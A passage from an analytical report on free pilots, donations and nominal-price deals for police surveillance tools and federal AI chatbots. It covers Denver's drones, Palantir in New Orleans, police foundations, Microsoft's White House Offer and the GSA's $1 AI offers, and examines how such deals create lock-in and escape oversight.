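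The police department published its own results while the trial was still running. Denver7's *Denver police quietly launch drones as first-responders* reports that, according to the department, the drones had provided critical information in 95 per cent of missions. The officers who flew the drones made that assessment.

Comparing two rival products would have been a good reason to run both pilots, but Flock was slow to start. The Post reported in December that only Skydio's drones had flown as first responders. AH Datalytics' compilation of published flight logs, *Denver Police Department, CO*, conflicts with this because it includes 58 October 2025 flights from a Flock dashboard. Even if those flights took place, they covered only about two weeks, compared with more than ten months of Skydio flights.

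The two free contracts also differ in how the vendors can use footage. Under its agreement, Skydio does not use Denver's footage to train its software or improve its product. Flock's contract lets the company anonymise footage and use it to train its algorithms and improve its services, so Flock could still get training data from an unpaid pilot.

Skydio's contract was due to end in March 2026, but AH Datalytics lists flights by Skydio drones up to 1 September, including 128 in the last 30 days of the log. The log does not show whether the department had extended the free trial or started paying.

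### The Los Angeles streetlight cameras

In September 2026 the Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners approved a free three-month pilot of Axon licence plate readers on streetlights. The same month, the board voted 3–0 for a separate ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon, which then went to the city council. The department already used plate readers and related services from Axon and Motorola Solutions, so the pilot mainly tested putting the readers in a new place.

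Axon pays for the pilot. A subcontractor, Ubicquia, clamps the cameras to the tops of streetlights, which power them. MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026) puts the number of cameras at 30. *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (Jany, 2026), a Los Angeles Times article, says the agreement would allow the deployment of "hundreds" of devices. The figure of 30 is the better guide to the size of the test because it comes from a description of the pilot proposal itself.

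On 6 October the council voted 10–4 to take over the board's decision, which put the pilot on hold. MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that Councilman Bob Blumenfield, whose district would get the cameras, did not want to slow down a project that people had already spent time and money on. Two weeks later, a committee voted 3–2 to recommend rejecting the pilot.

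Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted three things before the LAPD put up Axon's license plate readers: an independent audit of how police had used plate data, board oversight of data sharing, and tighter limits on which staff could search the data. On 27 October, the council voted nine to six for his motion to send the pilot back to the board, but the motion needed ten votes, so the pilot could go ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Council President Marqueece Harris-Dawson had co-sponsored the motion for the council to take over the decision but voted against sending the pilot back.

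Officials have described the pilot's purpose only in general terms. Dean Gialamas, the department's chief information officer, called it a test of whether the technology "suits the needs of the department" and of the communities asking for it. He promised that the police would evaluate it and report back before any longer-term decision. MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026) reports that Councilman John Lee, who supported the pilot, asked the board to audit the results before any expansion, including privacy, data retention, access and compliance with the rules. These checks are useful, but they would not show whether the system reads plates accurately.

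The department has a way to measure such errors. Commander Randy Goddard told the committee that an alert is not probable cause, and that officers must verify the plate and confirm its status through an independent source before acting. If officers recorded every alert that failed this check, the department would have a false-alert rate for its own streets by the end of the pilot. MyNewsLA's accounts of the hearings mention no plan to do so. The three-month pilot would have run until late January 2027 even if workers had installed the cameras the day after the vote.

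### Fall River's gunshot detectors

Fall River, Massachusetts, got a free period of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones meant to detect gunfire and alert the police, after it had tried to stop paying for the system. The city had used ShotSpotter since January 2013, and by 2017 it cost about $90,000 a year. Security Sales & Integration's *Mass. Police Dump ShotSpotter in Favor of Video Surveillance* reports that 21 of the 51 alerts up to that point in 2017 were false alarms. Local officials said that officers had missed real shootings while responding to false alarms. They partly blamed the city's hills, which made it harder for the sensors to locate a sound.

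That July, the police said they would not renew. The company kept the system running for free while it tried to fix the problems, and offered to help find grant money. In December Al Dupere, who led the police department, said he was pleased with the company's response. By April 2018 he had changed his mind, according to *After Too Many Shots Missed Fall River Mass Ends Deal with ShotSpotter*, an article from the local Herald News reprinted by GovTech. Dupere put accuracy at about 50 per cent, against the 90 per cent the company had promised. It is unclear whether his figure counted false alarms, missed shots or both. The system had also missed all seven shots in a killing that February.

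Fall River refused to include ShotSpotter, which by then cost $120,000 a year, in its next budget, and the company switched the service off. EFF cites the city as a place where police kept using a tool that they had declined to fund. They did so for about nine months, but the free service did not win the company a new contract.

The same thing may be happening in neighbouring New Bedford. Its ShotSpotter contract ended on 30 June 2026, after police concluded that the system was not worth the cost. The New Bedford Light reports that officers were still receiving alerts more than a month later. The police union's president had assumed that the company would turn the system off. A police spokesperson called ShotSpotter "a good partner" and said talks were continuing.

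### When a pilot works as adoption

A pilot is a test only if the department might stop using the product because of what it learns, and the arrangements in some of these cases made that unlikely.

A department that has not said what it wants to find out can call almost any result a success. Denver's police could point to fast drones and Los Angeles can point to useful alerts, but neither city publicly named a result that would lead it to give up the product. Fall River had the company's promise of 90 per cent accuracy, so Dupere could say that the system had failed. Stating a purpose helps only a little without a standard for success. The Calgary Police Service (2026), in Canada, announced a 90-day drone trial to assess effects on officers' awareness, decisions and public safety. That is clearer than a general promise to evaluate, but it leaves open how much improvement would justify keeping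 the drones.

Pilots can also easily run past their end dates once equipment is in place. Denver's eight-month camera pilot became a service that lasted until 2026, and the city's Skydio drones flew for at least five months after their first contract was due to end. An end date is more effective if use stops automatically unless someone with authority approves an extension. Nashville's limit of 45 flight days is one way to do this, provided the police do not simply agree to extend it.

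Negotiating a long contract during the pilot can make the test look like a formality. Los Angeles approved its pilot while a ten-year contract with the same vendor was pending, and Gialamas said the Axon agreement would be the template for all the department's plate-reader vendors. Such overlap can be innocent, since purchases take months and a department may want to avoid a gap in service. The larger contract is also separate from the streetlight pilot. Still, a department about to spend $235 million with a company has less freedom to act on bad news about one of its products.

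The clearest sign is service that continues after a refusal. Companies have good reason to offer this, because working equipment is easier to sell than equipment that workers would have to reinstall. Another reason, according to the 2025 annual report of ShotSpotter's owner, SoundThinking, is that government renewals are slow, so the company may provide service for months without knowing whether the customer will sign. This avoids an interruption for cities that intend to renew, but it can also keep residents under a system that their representatives voted against, as in Denver.

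### What departments gain from pilots

Police argue mainly that pilots let them try a tool in local conditions, compare rival products and avoid risking public money. Fall River best supports the first argument. A sales demonstration elsewhere would not have shown how well the microphones worked in the city's hilly terrain, and police learned about the false alarms by responding to them. However, most of that knowledge came from more than four years of paid use. The free months gave the city more evidence that the company's attempted fixes had not worked, without the expense of another year's fee.

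Denver's drone trial offers some support too, because it produced figures on arrival times and drone-only responses that marketing material could not have provided. Flynn defended the trial by saying the city might decide not to keep the drones: "That is the point of a pilot." But there were so few Flock flights that the police had little basis for choosing between the two companies. The switch from Flock's plate readers to Axon's followed a dispute about data sharing and was not based on a published comparison of their accuracy.

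The Los Angeles pilot has no results yet, so it cannot support the argument. But Blumenfield cited the time and money already spent as a reason to continue, which shows that a free trial can use up public resources before it begins. Officers in Fall River also spent time on false alarms, whether or not the city was paying. The city's mayor, Jasiel Correia, would still have accepted more free service. He refused to pay for a system that he said worked less than half the time, but criticised the company for "walking away" when it could have kept trying to improve the system. The company left its sensors in place in case better technology allowed it to return.

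## Gifts from vendors, police foundations and private donors

Unlike a trial, a gift has no end date that forces a decision, and the agency that accepts it may not have chosen the product. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance, describes a billionaire couple who heard about a surveillance aeroplane on a podcast and decided to pay for a trial with any police department that would accept it. They settled on Baltimore, where the plane secretly took millions of photographs over several months. The money went through a local charity. Private donors and charities don't have to follow a city's bidding rules, and public records laws usually don't cover them.

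Some vendors donate their products, as Palantir did in New Orleans. In other cases, a donor pays for a product that the donor or the police have already picked.

### Palantir in New Orleans

Palantir, a data analysis company, let New Orleans use its software for free from 2012 to 2018, and the city's police used it to pick out residents who might shoot someone or be shot. The journalist Ali Winston revealed the arrangement in an investigation for The Verge, which Type Investigations (2018) also published.

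James Carville, a Democratic political strategist and paid adviser to Palantir, said the company's police software project in New Orleans was "entirely my idea". He and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, flew to the city to meet Mayor Mitch Landrieu, who signed an agreement on 23 February 2012. The documents described Palantir's work as "pro bono", and it became part of NOLA For Life, the mayor's programme against violence. Licences and support for Palantir's police software can cost millions of dollars a year. The deal never went through procurement review because it was a donation and the New Orleans council has no vote on police contracts. Council members would probably have asked questions if they had seen it in a budget.

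The software linked records that the police had kept in separate databases. An analyst could enter a nickname, a phone number or part of a number plate and see connections to other people, cars, addresses and weapons. The records covered gangs, ballistics, probation, jail phone calls and social media posts. They also included field interview cards, which officers fill in after encounters with residents, even when they make no arrest. Officers completed more than 70,000 cards in 2011 and 2012, when the police chief was using the number of cards to judge their performance. A person officers stopped often would therefore have had more links in the system, whatever that person had done.

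Analysts traced the connections of everyone shot between 2011 and 2013 and listed about 3,900 people at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The police used Palantir's results to choose people for the CeaseFire programme, which summoned people on probation or parole to a meeting. Officials there offered them help with work and education and warned that they would be prosecuted to the fullest extent if they reoffended.

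Jeff Asher, who ran the analysis, told a Palantir conference in 2014 that "we can identify 30-40% of shooting victims". Even if he was right, that percentage does not show how many of the 3,900 people never had anything to do with a shooting. The city needed to know that before it used such a list to decide whom to warn or investigate.

Of the 308 people who attended the meetings up to March 2017, only seven completed vocational training and 32 found work at some point through a referral. Murders fell during the first two years, and Carville credited the project. Nicholas Corsaro, a criminologist at the University of Cincinnati who helped evaluate CeaseFire, found that the citywide fall coincided with the programme, but that the neighbourhoods it targeted had no statistically significant decline from its start date.

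Corsaro and his colleague Robin Engel had also helped design the police gang database. Neither knew it fed into Palantir's software until The Verge contacted them. The council president, Jason Williams, and the chair of its criminal justice committee, Susan Guidry, had never heard of the arrangement. Several defence lawyers said they had never seen Palantir's analysis among the evidence that prosecutors must share, and defendants could hardly challenge an analysis they did not know existed. In one gang trial, the government handed over more than 60,000 pages without mentioning the company, according to a source familiar with the case.

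Carville praised the partnership on the radio in 2014, without mentioning that he worked for Palantir, and the company included it in a 2015 report on its charitable work. But The Verge found no public presentation of the partnership in which anyone explained that the police were forecasting individuals' behaviour.

In return, New Orleans let Palantir use criminal and non-criminal records to train its forecasting software. From late 2013 the company offered Chicago's police a similar package, eventually for $3 million, and in a 2014 email it cited its "proven outcomes" in New Orleans. Chicago did not buy it. Access to valuable data might have counted as payment under the European definition of a public contract, but New Orleans treated the arrangement as philanthropy.

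The motive may still have been partly charitable, and Williams said he would look kindly on a system that protected people at risk. When a police analyst asked for numerical risk scores in 2016, Palantir's civil liberties engineer, Courtney Bowman, warned that an opaque score would give a false impression of certainty. This was good advice, but the city should not have had to depend on the vendor for it.

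The city extended the agreement three times, and the last extension was due to expire on 21 February 2018. Two weeks after Winston's article appeared, Landrieu's office said it would not renew the agreement.

### How police foundations work

Palantir also reached the Los Angeles police through a police foundation, a private charity that raises money for a department. The United States and Canada have more than 250 such foundations, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which wants cities to abolish them. Its report is advocacy, but it describes in useful detail how the money moves.

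A donor first gives money to the foundation, sometimes because the foundation has asked for help buying a particular item. In Los Angeles, the foundation asked the retailer Target for money to buy Palantir's software. The project puts the sum at $200,000 and EFF puts it at $178,000. A foundation's board then decides what to fund. One board member, at a foundation the report does not name, recalled 16 or 18 people listening to presentations and giving away $500,000 in an afternoon. Board members are typically business leaders, who may know little about policing or software.

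Next, the foundation buys the product or passes the money to the police. If it buys the product, the city's bidding rules generally don't apply. Finally, the department receives the gift, and local rules determine whether elected officials vote on it. The public may learn little from the foundation's tax return. For 2020, the Los Angeles foundation listed a single grant of more than $7.25 million for equipment, training, community outreach and youth programmes.

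Police foundations usually raise little compared with police budgets. New York's foundation raised $120 million over 45 years, less than 3 per cent of what the city's police spend in one year. Foundation money can still have a large effect on police technology, because most of a police budget pays for staff. Las Vegas's sheriff, Kevin McMahill, has said salaries and benefits take up almost all of his department's $1.5 billion budget.

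Some vendors are also donors. After courts ordered New York's police to test body cameras in 2013, the city's police foundation paid for a $60,000 pilot of cameras from VieVu and Taser (now Axon). Both companies also donated cameras through the foundation, and Taser gave cash. VieVu then won a $6.4 million contract over the objections of the city's comptroller, and the police later spent $54 million with Taser. The donors got their cameras into officers' hands before the city chose a supplier, but this does not prove that the gifts won the contracts, since the police had to buy cameras from somebody.

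The Atlanta Police Foundation raises money, but it also operates and maintains street cameras marked "Atlanta Police Department", according to Joy Ramsingh, a lawyer who took part in a court case against it and spoke to Rough Draft Atlanta (2025). The case began after the Atlanta Community Press Collective, a local news outlet, and Lucy Parsons Labs, a Chicago research group, asked the foundation in 2023 for emails and board papers about a police training centre that opponents call "Cop City". The foundation refused, although it had given records to other news outlets, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Judge orders Atlanta Police Foundation to release records related to 'Cop City'*.

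Judge Jane Barwick ruled for the two groups on 30 May 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Judge rules 'Cop City' foundation must comply with news outlet's records request* (2025). She found that Georgia's Open Records Act required the foundation to provide the documents and gave it 30 days to do so. The foundation had argued that releasing them would endanger people named in them. Barwick rejected that argument but thought it reasonable enough that she did not make the foundation pay the other side's legal fees (Atlanta Civic Circle, 2025).

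The ruling covers only the records in dispute. Barwick declined to declare the foundation a public body or to decide how the law would apply to future requests, so anyone who wants to know how the foundation chose its cameras may have to file a new lawsuit. The decision binds only the parties, though Ramsingh thought it would be persuasive elsewhere.

### San Francisco's investigation centre

San Francisco handled its largest police gift much more openly. In 2025 its police received a package worth about $9.4 million for the Real-Time Investigation Center, where officers monitor drone video, street cameras and licence plate alerts. The donors were Ripple Labs, a cryptocurrency company that Chris Larsen co-founded, and the San Francisco Police Community Foundation, which he set up in 2023, according to Mission Local (2025).

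The police commission approved the gifts in June, and the city's elected Board of Supervisors voted 9–2 for them on 29 July. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 388-25* (2025) lists what the money was for:

| Part of the gift | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| 12 drones and docks, with related software and data integration software | $5,277,000 |
| Video wall | $1,195,000 |
| Network, computers and IT services | $455,000 |
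| Staff parking and fibre internet | $323,000 |
| Sublease of Ripple's office until December 2026 | $2,132,000 |

The supervisors accepted the sublease through a separate resolution. They approved the foundation's gifts retroactively to 30 April and authorised the police to accept future gifts from the foundation for the centre while it stayed in Ripple's office. San Francisco normally requires the board to approve any donation worth more than $10,000, so by authorising future gifts in advance, the board gave up some control over later additions.

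On the same day, the board waived competitive bidding for anything the police bought with the foundation's money (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Ordinance No. 165-25*, 2025). It reasoned that the centre's existing building had 1960s wiring, power cuts and leaking ceilings, and that a normal solicitation would use up part of the time the new office was available, which ended in 2026. The time limit on the donated office thus became a reason to skip competition for products bought with a separate gift. The drones were also exempt from the city's surveillance ordinance because of a measure voters approved in 2024, which Larsen helped to fund.

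The board had some evidence that the centre was useful. It cited more than 500 arrests the centre had helped with and described two, one of them for a homicide. Neither document gives a false-alert rate or compares the drones with another company's, and neither measure can be worked out from the number of arrests.

The foundation offered another $3 million in April 2026. About $915,000 was for drone docks and counter-drone equipment. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Accept and Expend Gift* (2026), the remaining $2.085 million would go to technology and other needs in the second and third years, and the police would decide the details later because their needs were likely to change. This flexibility is sensible in a fast-moving market, but it means the supervisors would be approving products that nobody has chosen yet, so they can't ask how well those products work.

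The police commission approved the new gift on 15 July 2026, and it then went to the supervisors. That month, WIRED reported that live video from five of the city's police drones had been accessible online for more than seven months through a shared link. 48 Hills' *Billionaire Chris Larsen gifts more millions to SF's growing surveillance state* (2026), strongly critical of the programme, attributes the exposure to the police department's misuse of the drone maker's software. The same mistake could have happened with drones the city had bought, but it shows that the security of a donated system needs checking after delivery as well as before.

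### When the donor has invested in the vendor

Ben Horowitz, the main private donor to the Las Vegas police, has a more direct interest in the products he funds than Larsen, whose company deals in cryptocurrency. Horowitz co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in Flock Safety and Skydio, the companies whose plate readers and drones Denver tried for free. In *Safety First*, Horowitz (2024) wrote that he and his wife, Felicia, had given about $6.3 million towards Flock and Skydio products. They gave another $400,000 for emergency call software from Prepared911. He identified all three companies as part of his firm's portfolio.

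Horowitz published these figures after learning that the news site TechCrunch was preparing an article about his donations. TechCrunch found, according to DroneXL (2024), that when Skydio sent the police a proposal in 2023, the department's chief of staff, Mike Gennaro, forwarded it to Horowitz. When Horowitz asked about deployment, Gennaro replied, "Whatever you want, Ben." The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Blurring the lines* (2025) describes other emails, which show that the police kept Horowitz informed about where they were putting plate readers. He also asked why they needed a certain number of drone stations in each neighbourhood. A donor might reasonably ask how the police will spend his money, but Horowitz's firm also stood to gain if the products did well.

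The police became a useful reference customer. Sheriff McMahill appeared with Flock's founder at a summit for the venture firm's investors, in a talk published as *Drones, Data, and Deterrence* (Ulevitch, Langley and McMahill, 2024). Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, told The Nevada Independent that the donor had a financial interest in proving that Flock worked in Las Vegas so that it could sell elsewhere.

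Horowitz argues that public bodies struggle to budget for new technology and that his gifts gave the police a "running start". He reports that homicides fell from 101 to 80 between 2023 and 2024, and shootings from 668 to 525. Those are large drops, but he doesn't compare them with results in places that lacked the technology. For Flock alone, he reports that stolen vehicle alerts rose by 48 per cent, from 2,841 to 4,194, while arrests rose by 17 per cent, from 544 to 639, so arrests per 100 alerts fell from about 19 to 15. Officers may have been recovering more cars with nobody inside, or the system may have been producing more useless alerts, but his figures don't show which.

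The gifts continued in October 2025, when the Horowitz Family Foundation gave almost $1.9 million for plate readers and $2.47 million for supporting software. The Nevada Independent found these gifts in the minutes of a police fiscal committee. The department operates about 200 Flock cameras but did not have to hold a public hearing on them, because it had not bought them with public money. The county commission did not discuss the cameras in 2025. Under the 2023 contract, Flock may use the data for "any purpose".

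None of this proves that Las Vegas got bad products or that the police did Horowitz favours. Robert Vargas, a University of Chicago professor who studies the politics of policing, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that there was little hard evidence about the effects of private donations. He worried that donated technology gets "the benefit of the doubt" when it should go through public vetting.

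### Grants are different from gifts

A government grant can also give a city free equipment, but the money comes from taxpayers and has public conditions. The funding body decides what its programme will pay for, and the recipient usually has to apply and account for the spending. In October 2025, for example, officials in Washoe County, Nevada, put a $30,000 increase in a drug enforcement grant on a public agenda (Washoe County, 2025). The increase brought the total to $130,000 for licence plate readers, and the county did not have to contribute. Residents could comment, although the county was being asked to accept the money retroactively for a grant period that had started in January 2024.

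According to EFF, the vendor Flock and Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police, help departments find grants for plate readers and tailor their applications. A department that chooses a vendor's product before looking for money skips the comparison that a solicitation is meant to provide.

Grants, like gifts, can leave a city with later bills. In Sumner, Washington, the grant for license plate readers covered only the first year. The city would pay roughly $39,000 a year after that, or $156,000 of a five-year cost of about $206,000. A council that looks only at the first year would miss about three-quarters of the five-year cost.

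Cities can also give public money to police foundations. TLDR Gov's *Finance, Governance and Public Safety Committee* (2025) lists a proposal before a Kansas City council committee in November 2025 to give the local police foundation $500,000 from the city's general fund for police technology. If a city does this without attaching its own purchasing rules, a private charity can choose products with taxpayers' money.

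### Does a public vote solve the problem?

San Francisco's supervisors knew who was giving what, and residents could find out before the final vote. A gift can get more public attention than a purchase, since the city's $10,000 threshold for donations is far below the $500,000 at which Denver's council must approve a contract. A public vote also gives officials a chance to refuse, which New Orleans council members never had.

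A council may approve such a gift after little review. In August 2025 a Los Angeles council committee recommended that the council accept $242,250 worth of plate readers from the police foundation and thank the donor, according to the Los Angeles City Council (2025). Neither of the city's two main financial offices had completed an analysis. The council adopted the recommendation on 10 September. The Los Feliz Neighborhood Council's *Community Impact Statement* (2025) opposed the gift, but the copy in the council's file is dated 23 September, after the vote. In December the committee considered another gift of plate readers, worth $35,000, and the Los Angeles City Council's *Public Safety Committee Report* (2025) again recommended approval and thanks without a financial analysis.

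The city's police did more preparation before asking for donated drones. They had tested several vendors' equipment since June 2025 and selected Skydio, according to the LAPD's *Drone as First Responder Program* (2026). They then asked the police foundation for $2.1 million. The gift and a $1.8 million grant would together pay for a three-year contract, according to CBS News' *LAPD receives $2.1 million donation to expand drone program*. The police commission unanimously approved the donation after public comment, but the city council also had to vote before the police could accept the money. The department, rather than the donor, appears to have led the choice of product.

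A public vote is useful, but officials also need evidence about the product and rules about the donor. San Francisco has such a rule for the donated professional help it receives through a programme called Civic Bridge. An agreement for the programme kept the city's normal procurement rules in force, and a donor who is instrumental in writing the scope of work for a future purchase cannot bid on that purchase.

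## Nominal prices, and how a trial becomes a lasting contract

When a one-dollar deal expires, the agency must pay a higher price, switch to another product or go without. By then, its employees may have used the software every day for a year. The agency may stay even when a cheaper or better product is available because leaving would cost too much. Economists call this lock-in, and it can happen even when the product is good and the vendor is honest.

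### How dependence builds up

Dependence starts with installation. Technicians connect the product to the agency's accounts, records and security systems, and they may remove the software that did the job before. If the product is an AI assistant, employees then save instructions, upload documents and build shared projects in it, which a rival's product may not be able to import. Managers rewrite office procedures assuming the tool will be there.

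Habit can keep an agency with a vendor even when its files are easy to move. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specialises in government procurement law, said in a 2026 webinar that she would "weep" if she had to delete her own Claude account and the projects in it. According to FedScoop, she thinks cheap chatbots have already tied agencies to one product through habit, though perhaps not technically, because most people would rather stay than migrate.

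An agency can also lose the skills it would need to stop using the system. If a chatbot has summarised every case file for two years, new caseworkers may never have learned to summarise one themselves. The people who ran the previous system, who are also the best able to notice when a summary is wrong, may have moved to other jobs.

At renewal, the vendor knows how heavily the agency uses the product, while the agency has a deadline and may not have tested an alternative. The agency will often accept the vendor's price, sometimes through a sole-source award on the grounds that only the current vendor can keep the service running.

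### A renewal in numbers

Suppose a state licensing office gives 1,000 employees an AI assistant, Product A, free for a year. After that, Product A costs $300 per employee per year. Product B does the same work equally well for $240. Moving the office's saved work and reconnecting its records to Product B would cost $90,000, and retraining each employee for four hours at $40 an hour would cost another $160,000. The office wants a three-year contract.

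| Cost over three years | Renew Product A | Switch to Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $900,000 | $720,000 |
| Moving files and reconnecting records | $0 | $90,000 |
| Retraining | $0 | $160,000 |
| Total | $900,000 | $970,000 |

The office saves $70,000 by renewing A, the more expensive product. A's vendor could raise its price to about $323 per employee before switching to B became cheaper. If the office had compared the products before the free year, when neither was installed, and assumed equal set-up costs, it would have found B $180,000 cheaper over the same period.

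Over five years, the difference in licence fees adds up to $300,000, more than the $250,000 cost of switching. But if the office renews one year at a time, it compares a $60,000 saving with a $250,000 cost at each renewal, so it never leaves.

The totals would be the same if Product A made more mistakes than B in licence applications.

### Microsoft's White House Offer

The fullest account of a free trial becoming a lasting contract in the US federal government concerns security software that Microsoft gave away before the chatbot deals. In the summer of 2021, President Joe Biden asked technology executives to help defend federal agencies after a series of cyberattacks, including one in which Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal government documents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services.

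ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on what the company called the White House Offer. Most of its sources inside the effort spoke anonymously. Karan Sondhi, a former salesperson who spoke on the record, now works for Trellix, a competitor. Microsoft disputes the former employees' account of its motives but confirms much of how the offer worked.

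Many federal employees had a Microsoft licence called the G3. The company's advanced security tools came only with the G5, whose retail price was nearly 60 per cent higher. Salespeople had tried for years to sell agencies the G5, but officials balked at the price, and agencies already had other vendors' products for some of the same jobs. The Biden administration wanted Microsoft to include the tools in agencies' existing licences. Microsoft would not give them away permanently, but offered them free for up to a year.

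Earlier in 2021, Microsoft had offered agencies a free one-year trial of an auditing tool, but fewer had accepted than the company wanted. Sondhi said customers may not use a free product because installing it and retraining staff is a nuisance. This time Microsoft also supplied free consultants to install the upgrades and train employees. One proposal gave the consultants government desks and phones and access to federal computer networks. Former salespeople said this help would make the upgrades "sticky", because employees would come to rely on them in their daily work.

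Three people who worked in sales said that Wes Anderson, the vice president in charge of Microsoft's Defense Department teams, wanted forecasts of which customers would pay for the G5 after the free period. Microsoft replied that organisations in nearly every industry make forecasts. That is true, but managers were planning for paid renewals while agencies were still deciding whether they wanted the product. According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Sondhi said that many civilian agencies also upgraded.

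Salespeople also advised agencies to drop competing security products, which they said the G5 made redundant. Microsoft internally called this the "take-out" strategy. An agency has good reason not to pay twice for the same protection, but dropping the other product makes it harder to leave the G5 later, because the agency would first have to buy and install a replacement. Executives at Trellix and Proofpoint, another security company, said they had lost federal business after the deals.

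Microsoft signed gratuitous services agreements for the consultants, promising in writing not to charge for their work, and treated the software as a "100% discount" on the agencies' existing contracts.

Several lawyers told ProPublica that this was not good enough. Eve Lyon, who worked on federal procurement for four decades, thought the agreements might make the deals technically legal but not right. Tillipman said the free services let agencies avoid a competition and locked them in for future purchases. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the free upgrades could violate the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchases, which forbids employees to accept gratuities from a company that wants government business. He compared the upgrades to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope of selling it one, but knew of no earlier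 case that had applied the rule this way. Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, saw possible "exclusionary conduct", since Microsoft had made its product hard to leave before rivals had a chance to compete.

Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, answered that the company's "sole goal" had been to meet an urgent request from the administration. He said that agencies were free to use other vendors and that Microsoft had no guarantee they would buy. He also said that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust concerns. Tim Wu, the presidential adviser who had taken Microsoft's call, denied approving anything, and a company spokesperson then said that Faehl had been misinformed.

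Agencies probably did benefit, because they got stronger security tools during a period of serious attacks without waiting for a purchase to go through. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors, though it declined to name them, and its chief information officer at the time, John Sherman, said "we knew it worked". The renewals alone don't show whether customers kept the G5 because it was the best product or because leaving had become too expensive.

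### One dollar for a whole agency

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, began its OneGov programme in April 2025, according to MeriTalk. Under the programme, GSA negotiates one set of prices with a software company so that agencies don't each have to bargain for the same product. Several of the AI deals that followed had nominal prices.

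In August 2025 GSA offered agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Anthropic's Claude followed within a week, also for $1, and then Google's Gemini for $0.47. A later deal offered Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, for $0.42 over 18 months. Commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to a competitor's legal complaint cited in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025). At those prices, an agency with 10,000 employees would pay $2.4 million to $4.2 million a year.

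Claude's price is not entirely clear. GSA (2025) announced it for "Just $1" to all three branches of government, but GSA's *OneGov IT*, a web page for government buyers, later listed the price as $1 per user. The hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees would have paid either $1 or $10,000, both trivial next to the ordinary price.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, which made them available to about 3.4 million people. In September GSA put the number at roughly 3.5 million federal employees. These figures include everyone with access, many of whom may rarely open a chatbot. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had more than a million users across federal, state and local governments.

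GSA also credits the AI deals with saving about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each employee with access, which is close to the price of a one-year commercial licence. If GSA calculated the savings from list prices, the total includes licences that agencies would never have bought for all their staff.

GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. Its page for buyers explains that agencies can still choose between products and must follow the FAR's normal ordering rules, which include getting quotes. This is a safeguard, but comparing first-year prices means little when one product costs a dollar. A useful comparison would cover several years, and buyers had little information about prices after the first. FedScoop reported that, as late as August 2026, the reseller Carahsoft's Gemini page stated only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. Its ChatGPT page mentioned price tiers based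 on the number of users and ruled out automatic renewal, and its Claude page gave only the end date.

Microsoft also joined OneGov, offering agencies its Copilot assistant free for the first year and a 70 per cent discount on upgrading from its G3 licence to G5. Microsoft had given away the same upgrade in 2021 and was still selling it in 2026, which suggests that some agencies had not taken it or had not kept it.

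### Security approval and accuracy tests

The main outside check on these products concerns security. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, reviews whether cloud services protect government data well enough. GSA's current price list, *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", GSA's new term for AI), requires cloud providers to have FedRAMP authorisation or to be "in the process of obtaining" it. On the same page, GSA tells buyers to consult their own security staff about an authority to operate, the formal permission to run a system on an agency's network.

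Agencies could therefore order some products before FedRAMP had finished reviewing them. Anthropic included Claude for Enterprise in its $1 offer in August 2025. More than a year later, Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) described Claude Enterprise as still in process for authorisation at FedRAMP's moderate level. A separate product, Claude for Government, runs at the high level. In the Grok announcement, GSA offered agencies an "upgrade path" to subscriptions in line with FedRAMP standards, which suggests the 42-cent version did not meet them.

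FedRAMP authorisation may now involve less scrutiny than it once did. In an article comparing the OneGov prices with the White House Offer, ProPublica reports that FedRAMP says it operates with "an absolute minimum of support staff", and that former employees called it little more than a rubber stamp. Outside assessors paid by the vendors do much of the checking. GSA denies that this creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and says that FedRAMP has strengthened its oversight.

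Even a thorough security review would not measure how often a chatbot misstates a benefit rule or omits something important from a case summary. GSA advises buyers to define the problem first, try a product with a small group and measure the results. The advice is sensible, but GSA presents it as best practice, and an agency can place an order without following it. According to the announcement of the Grok deal, agencies will get training and help from xAI engineers in using the product, much as Microsoft had supplied consultants. The announcement describes no accuracy or safety test that Grok had to pass.

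In 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies could test models for free. By November 2026, GSA was charging a platform fee plus usage costs. An agency could still get Gemini for its whole workforce for 47 cents, so using Gemini had become cheaper than testing it on USAi.

### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells its own generative AI platform to government, quickly challenged the deals. On 15 August 2025 it filed protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears companies' complaints about federal contracts. It objected first to the ChatGPT and Claude offers and then to the Gemini offer.

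As a competitor, Ask Sage stood to gain from stopping the offers, but its arguments were serious. It argued that the $1 price was out of line with commercial practice and would lock agencies in, weakening later competition. According to Bell, it also complained that prices for later years were unclear and that some of the products lacked the required security authorisations. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports that Ask Sage's case against the Gemini deal raised the same basic issues.

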